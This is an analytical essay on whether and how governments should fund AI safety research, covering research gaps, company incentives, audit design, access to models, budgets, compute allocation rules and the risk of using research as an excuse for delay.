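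*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a different gap in research from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The low university figure suggests that more money alone may not lead academics to fill the gap. A funder would have to ask for this research specifically and get the researchers data on how people use the models.

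The main objection to this premise is that companies already do a lot of safety research and have good commercial reasons to do so. A company loses sales if its chatbot insults customers. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot safer reduces these losses and takes business from the others. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

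The developer, however, may spend too little. Suppose that $1 million of extra safety training would save five agencies $400,000 each. The agencies would save $2 million in total, but the developer gets back only what it can add to its fees. If it can charge them 40% of the savings, it will earn $800,000, which is less than the training costs, so it won't do the training. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason people want governments to study frontier AI.

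AI developers have the least commercial reason to fund research on harms that their customers don't notice or don't suffer. They also have little reason to fund methods that every developer needs, since rivals would share the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the EU and California expect developers to assess their most serious risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

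The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once filled a similar gap for reactors. Its Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex machine by breaking the catastrophe down into smaller failures. Other industries later adopted the approach, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it won't transfer easily to AI, because it assumes engineers can list most of the possible failures in advance.

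### Whether regulators need more than company studies

OpenAI accepts part of this premise. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for representative government, rather than private companies acting alone, to decide how society manages frontier risks. The company was also trying to influence a law at the time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. Even a government with the authority to decide would have trouble reaching a decision that OpenAI disliked if all its evidence came from OpenAI.

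A dispute over the speed of AI progress shows why a second source of evidence helps. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to help build the tools to slow down automated AI development if necessary. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, checked the evidence behind their letter. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its latest models had improved faster than the earlier trend, but tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. The two used different tests, so Anthropic may still be right. But a government with access to only one set of results would have been more confident than it should have been. IFP concluded that evaluating such claims takes more than open letters and companies' private studies.

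Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give a good reason for regulators to rely on companies anyway. They assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They therefore want governments to start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and let companies work out how to comply.

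The same paper also assumes that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, so it calls for regulators and other outsiders to watch closely how companies apply the principles. It says regulators are better at judging whether a company's methods are adequate than at writing detailed rules. But judging takes knowledge, and the paper describes building that capacity as urgent. This is a stronger argument for modest public research, enough to tell a good safety argument from a bad one, than for a public laboratory that competes with the companies.

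Paying universities to check the safety of AI systems would not automatically make the checks independent. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Public grants would at least give such researchers another source of income.

### Which evaluations a public body should run itself

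A government can't check everything, so it needs a way to choose what to check. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine regulated industries, mostly in the United States, organise their audits. The cases include aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cyber security of nuclear plants. Each audit involves designing the check, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work themselves where the risks were severe or poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive.

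Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step method:

1. **Criticality.** Ask how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check the company's claims and how sensitive the information is. If the answers are high, the auditor should be a public body or someone the government appoints.
2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. Large numbers of routine audits favour private firms.
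3. **Suitable auditors.** Give each part of the audit to the kind of auditor that best fits those answers.

An audit is critical when a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, because the risk is hard to measure and a mistake could kill people who had never used the model. It is hard to know how much the model's advice would help in a real laboratory. A convincing test might need trials with volunteers, and the results could be useful to an attacker.

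There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a public body could probably keep up with new models. It would need biologists as well as AI engineers, and governments can already give them security clearance. The public body should therefore collect most of the evidence and make the final judgement, perhaps with outside specialists it appoints. The developer could help set up the model, and the public body, the specialists and the developer could all help design the test. A private firm could run the test under public supervision if it were only a standard set of multiple-choice biology questions.

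Stein and colleagues described who does the audits but did not measure how well the audits work, so a government that copies the pattern may also copy its mistakes. Their result also depends on how dangerous people think frontier AI is. On their scale from 1 to 3, which covers those risk factors along with market concentration and a few others, accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cyber security 2.66, while advanced AI could score anything from 1.7 to 2.86.

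### Whether outsiders can get enough access

Access is the weakest part of the argument at present, because both AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with the developers.

Supporters can reply that much useful research needs little special access. In black-box testing, a researcher gives a model questions or tasks and studies the answers, which any customer can do if the terms of service allow it. White-box testing means examining the model's internal workings, and grey-box testing falls in between. Stein and colleagues suggest that outsiders develop tests on open models and then apply those tests to closed ones. Delaney and colleagues think universities may be especially well suited to interpretability, because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models.

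But nobody can use an open model to study how a company trains, monitors and uses its own unreleased models. For the gravest risks, Stein and colleagues think public bodies need grey-box or white-box access to models and access to the company's facilities. The economist Scott Wallsten worries about what researchers have to do to get this access. His *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) argues that institutions that depend on companies' goodwill drift towards consensus and away from uncomfortable findings.

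Without access, a government also finds it harder to learn what to ask for. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, healthcare and several other industries learned from years of continued access. This helped them write more standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

The premise is therefore true of only some research. A government could fund test design and work on open models now. It could make funding for research on training runs conditional on the developer granting access, so that researchers don't spend years waiting for it.

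### Whether an affordable budget would buy results in time

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. That is somewhat more than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends on research, so a rich country could easily afford it, though it might not pay for much AI safety research.

If CAISI had 100 researchers who used AI at OpenAI's October rate, it would spend about $60 million of the $84 million on AI. That would leave $24 million, or $240,000 per researcher, for pay, offices, security and everything else. A company could offer many of them more than that in salary alone.

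Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of people to audit AI. At the same rate of AI use, 300 researchers would cost $180 million a year before salaries. The staffing estimate is very uncertain. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of public staff in other industries to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cyber security 1,250 to 2,000, although the nuclear figure was based on only 40 actual staff. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work, since a developer that doubles its sales may still have the same number of models to test.

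Speed may be a bigger problem than money. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research by 2028. If a government takes a year to choose projects and researchers take three more to finish them, the first results would arrive in about 2031. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a research consortium with more flexible funding and a fellowship to bring technical experts into the field. These could shorten the wait, though faster grants don't shorten the experiments themselves.

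AI itself might speed up safety research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for about a week. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for the people. If models outperform people by this much on many safety problems, a small public team could get results much sooner by spending more on computing power. The government can't match companies' salaries or their spending on AI, and the salary gap would then matter less and the spending gap more.

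The premise looks most plausible for methods that can be reused on many later models. It looks least plausible for a full independent test of every new model, because the public body would have to buy large amounts of AI usage each time.

### Whether something else would work better

Orders and paid audits work best for established tests, and "state of the art" risk modelling is not yet established. Public research can therefore make orders and audits more useful. Once a test is established, the company should normally pay for it.

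Insurance might pay for some safety research without public grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a law requiring frontier developers to buy insurance. If the insurers formed a joint association, or the developers jointly owned their insurer, members could share the cost of safety research that reduced claims without worrying that rivals would get the results for free. The paper still calls public grants "essential" for exploratory research. An insurer would also have little reason to study harms that never lead to a claim, such as slow effects on users that nobody can trace to a particular company.

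Philanthropy is harder to dismiss. Dorshow thinks it is too limited in money and scope, but it can move quickly and doesn't depend on the government of the day. Three foundations funded Strauss and colleagues' study of neglected topics. The main weakness of philanthropy is that a few donors can decide what an entire field studies. Wallsten gives the example of a Georgetown University research centre that relies heavily on one funder.

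Wallsten proposes a new research institute outside government, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. It would follow the example of the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed many of the basic ideas of nuclear strategy after the Second World War. The institute would study competition between developers, whether safety rules change what companies do, and how countries could verify an agreement. Unlike AISI, it would not need access to anyone's models.

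Wallsten's design responds to the failures of other institutions. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its mission within two years. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though the institute was influential and still had funding. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely paid for, became what Wallsten calls "a very well-funded conversation". The new institute would therefore have its own board and an endowment that donors could not take back. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need about $300 million to start.

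This would be cheap compared with some other plans. One proposed "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, has a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. But Wallsten's institute could be slow. RAND took about 15 years to develop its ideas, and some AI companies expect to automate their own research within two years. The institute also could not replace model testing, which Wallsten leaves to companies, safety institutes and engineering bodies.

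A government could pay for such an endowment itself. The institute would then have no annual government budget to be threatened, although the politicians who set it up would still influence its first board and mandate.

### Making companies move computing power to safety

A regulator could also make developers use more of their own computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models stronger. To do more safety research, the company must take computing power from one of the other two, and Gan asks which choice would hurt customers less. The model does not include government funding.

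At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. The company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. Gan then compares ways to reduce the risk of a catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a fixed amount.

Whether computing power should be taken from capability research depends on how much of it can go to customers once that research ends. If all of it can, customers' share jumps to 95%. They would lose a lot from a delay, so they do better to give up some service now and let capability research continue at full speed. If none of it can, they lose little from a delay, and some computing power should come from capability research too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the work is finished. The model's main assumption is that customers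 will then get all the computing power they can use.

Gan finds that the extra safety research should come early. Customers lose less at that stage because the models are weaker and there is less computing power to give up, and what researchers learn early reduces the danger for longer. In one version, customers initially get 24.2% of the computing power instead of 45%, and safety gets 25.8%. The shares return to normal about a third of the way through the growth in capability. This plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, compared with 58% if the company spreads the extra safety work evenly. Gan took the 75% assumption from another group's example, so only the comparison between plans is informative.

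The best source of extra computing power can easily change. When capability research uses more than 64% of the computing power, taking the extra from there is cheaper whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for something other than paying customers. On those figures, Anthropic should take the extra computing power from capability research, although the 73% also includes free users and some safety work.

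A rule like this could provide far more computing power than a public research budget could buy. But Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce the split. To do that, the regulator would need experts who could tell safety research from ordinary product research. So even if companies paid for most of the research, the government would still have to pay for some experts of its own, preferably before the rule took effect.

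### Subsidies and stronger models

Public funding could do harm by saving rich companies money they would otherwise have spent on safety research. If a government spends $10 million on a safety method and a developer then cancels its own $6 million project, the public has paid $10 million for only $4 million of extra research. Dorshow points to the US National Institutes of Health, whose research funding led to more biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a drug company has to pay for trials before it can sell a drug, while an AI developer could more easily cut its research and use the public results.

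Governments can limit this problem by funding subjects that companies have little commercial reason to study. Delaney and colleagues hoped their survey would help funders do this. Governments can also recover some of the cost from industry. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, as happened with training on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between the two kinds of research. Governments spend so little compared with AI companies that most of their grants would hardly affect the pace of progress, but one good idea can have a much larger effect than its funding would suggest. The risk of speeding up progress is probably low for research on how to investigate incidents, and higher for methods that make a model follow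 instructions better. A funder could ask reviewers to assess this risk before it approves a project, though nobody in the 2010s could have been sure how useful human feedback would become.

### The dispute over evidence and delay

Some people think politicians and companies call for more research to put off regulation. Hiscott compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

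People who want to wait for evidence argue that most proposed rules are premature and could block useful products. Wallsten shares some of this concern, because in a field that moves this fast, a badly chosen rule can misdirect investment and becomes harder to reverse as companies organise themselves around it. Wallsten thinks nobody yet knows what, if anything, governments should regulate about AI development.

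The tobacco comparison has limits, as Hiscott accepts. Tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of their products, while several heads of AI companies talk about the risks of theirs. Hiscott suspects that some of them do this to look like the only people who can solve the problem. That may be true, but it is a different tactic from denying the danger.

Waiting is risky even for people who want good evidence. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers learning enough to act and the industry gaining enough political power to shape the rules in its own favour. A long research programme could help the regulator learn but still leave it too weak to use what it has learned.

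The two sides could agree on more than they seem to. Hiscott wants research institutes independent of industry, and rules requiring developers to register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor the effects. These rules leave companies free to build what they like while producing the evidence the other side is asking for. IFP suggests setting thresholds in advance, so that the government acts only if AI research becomes automated to a specified degree. Similarly, a funder could announce which decision a study is for, when the regulator will make that decision, and what will happen if the results are still unclear by then. This would make it harder to use the study as an excuse to wait.

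### Five research questions, sorted

The National Research Council's 1986 rules for nuclear research also help to decide who should fund research on AI. Under these rules, the main beneficiary normally pays unless the regulator needs independence, speed or an answer to a very uncertain question.

| Research question | Who should pay | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a new model safe enough to release?** | The developer, partly through a compulsory fee | The developer, with a public body testing for the gravest risks and private auditors doing routine tests |
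| **Is anything going wrong in a training run?** | The developer | The developer, with public inspectors who can see the records |
| **How do models work inside?** (basic interpretability) | Government and developers, each for its own projects | Universities and public laboratories on open models, and developers on their own |
| **What caused an incident?** | Government, which can bill the developer afterwards | A public investigator, with the developer's help |
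| **How does AI affect users over many years?** | Government, possibly from an industry levy | Universities, using data that companies have to provide |

Testing before release mainly benefits the developer, which wants to sell the model, so the developer should pay for most of it instead of taxpayers. If the developer can't withhold the fee, the testers also have less reason to be lenient. The government should pay to develop new tests where no good test exists yet.

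Monitoring has to happen during the training run, often on systems that hold the developer's most valuable secrets, so an outside team could not easily take it over. But the developer may not want to stop an expensive run because of an ambiguous warning, so someone else should be able to look at the same records. Public money could pay for research on which warning signs matter.

Whether governments should fund basic interpretability research is a close call. Everyone benefits from it, which is a good reason for public funding, but companies already do a lot of it. A government should look for projects that companies are leaving out, such as checking whether a published method works on models from other developers.

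An incident investigation needs to be fast and independent of the developer, which has the records and may be at fault. The investigator should have a standing budget, because negotiating over who will pay could take weeks, and the evidence might be gone by then. Dorshow argues that the same research could also show when and why models take unwanted actions, which would help prevent future incidents.

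Research on **long-term effects on users** has the clearest case for public funding. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that studied long-term effects for ten years might produce evidence for the people suing it, and would wait a long time for any commercial benefit. But only the companies have detailed records of what people say to their chatbots, so publicly funded researchers would need access to them, with strong protection for users' privacy.

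### How size and secrecy affect the argument

Some of the premises depend on how large and rich the AI sector is, and others on how much it keeps secret.

| Premise | Effect of the sector's size | Effect of its secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies leave questions under-studied | Small. Rich companies can afford the research but may still lack a motive. | Moderate. Outsiders can't tell an unstudied question from an unpublished answer. |
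| Company studies are not enough | Small | Large. Regulators could check more of the studies if they had the raw data. |
| Outsiders can get enough access | Small | Large |
| An affordable budget is enough | Large. Companies bid up salaries, and heavy use of AI sets the standard for research. | Moderate. Researchers waste time working around missing information. |
| The alternatives are worse | Moderate. Donors can't match the companies' computing power. | Large. Orders and audits work poorly when nobody knows what to ask for. |
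| The funding does little harm | Large. It is harder to justify subsidising very rich companies. | Moderate. Companies could use public results without sharing their own. |

The number of companies matters as well as their wealth. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one public team can test all of their models, but losing access to one developer would leave a large gap in its testing.

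If governments gained a legal right to examine frontier models, training records and company safety studies, the access premise would be much stronger, including for unreleased models. There would be less reason to repeat company studies, because a regulator could often check the raw data, as the FDA does with drug trials. Orders to companies would also work better, because the regulator would know more about what to order. The government might therefore need less money to answer each question.

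A regulator would need no less expertise if it had the right to inspect training runs, because it would learn very little from records that nobody on its staff understood. The best use of public money would shift from outside attempts to guess what the companies are doing towards skilled inspectors and secure computers. Stein and colleagues also want security clearances for people who examine the internal workings of highly capable models, because their findings could help an attacker.

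In the sorting example, a legal right of access would most affect research on training runs and incidents, because a developer could no longer withhold its records from public staff. It would help research on long-term effects only if it covered data about users as well as models. It would affect basic interpretability research the least, because researchers can already do much of that work on models they have downloaded.
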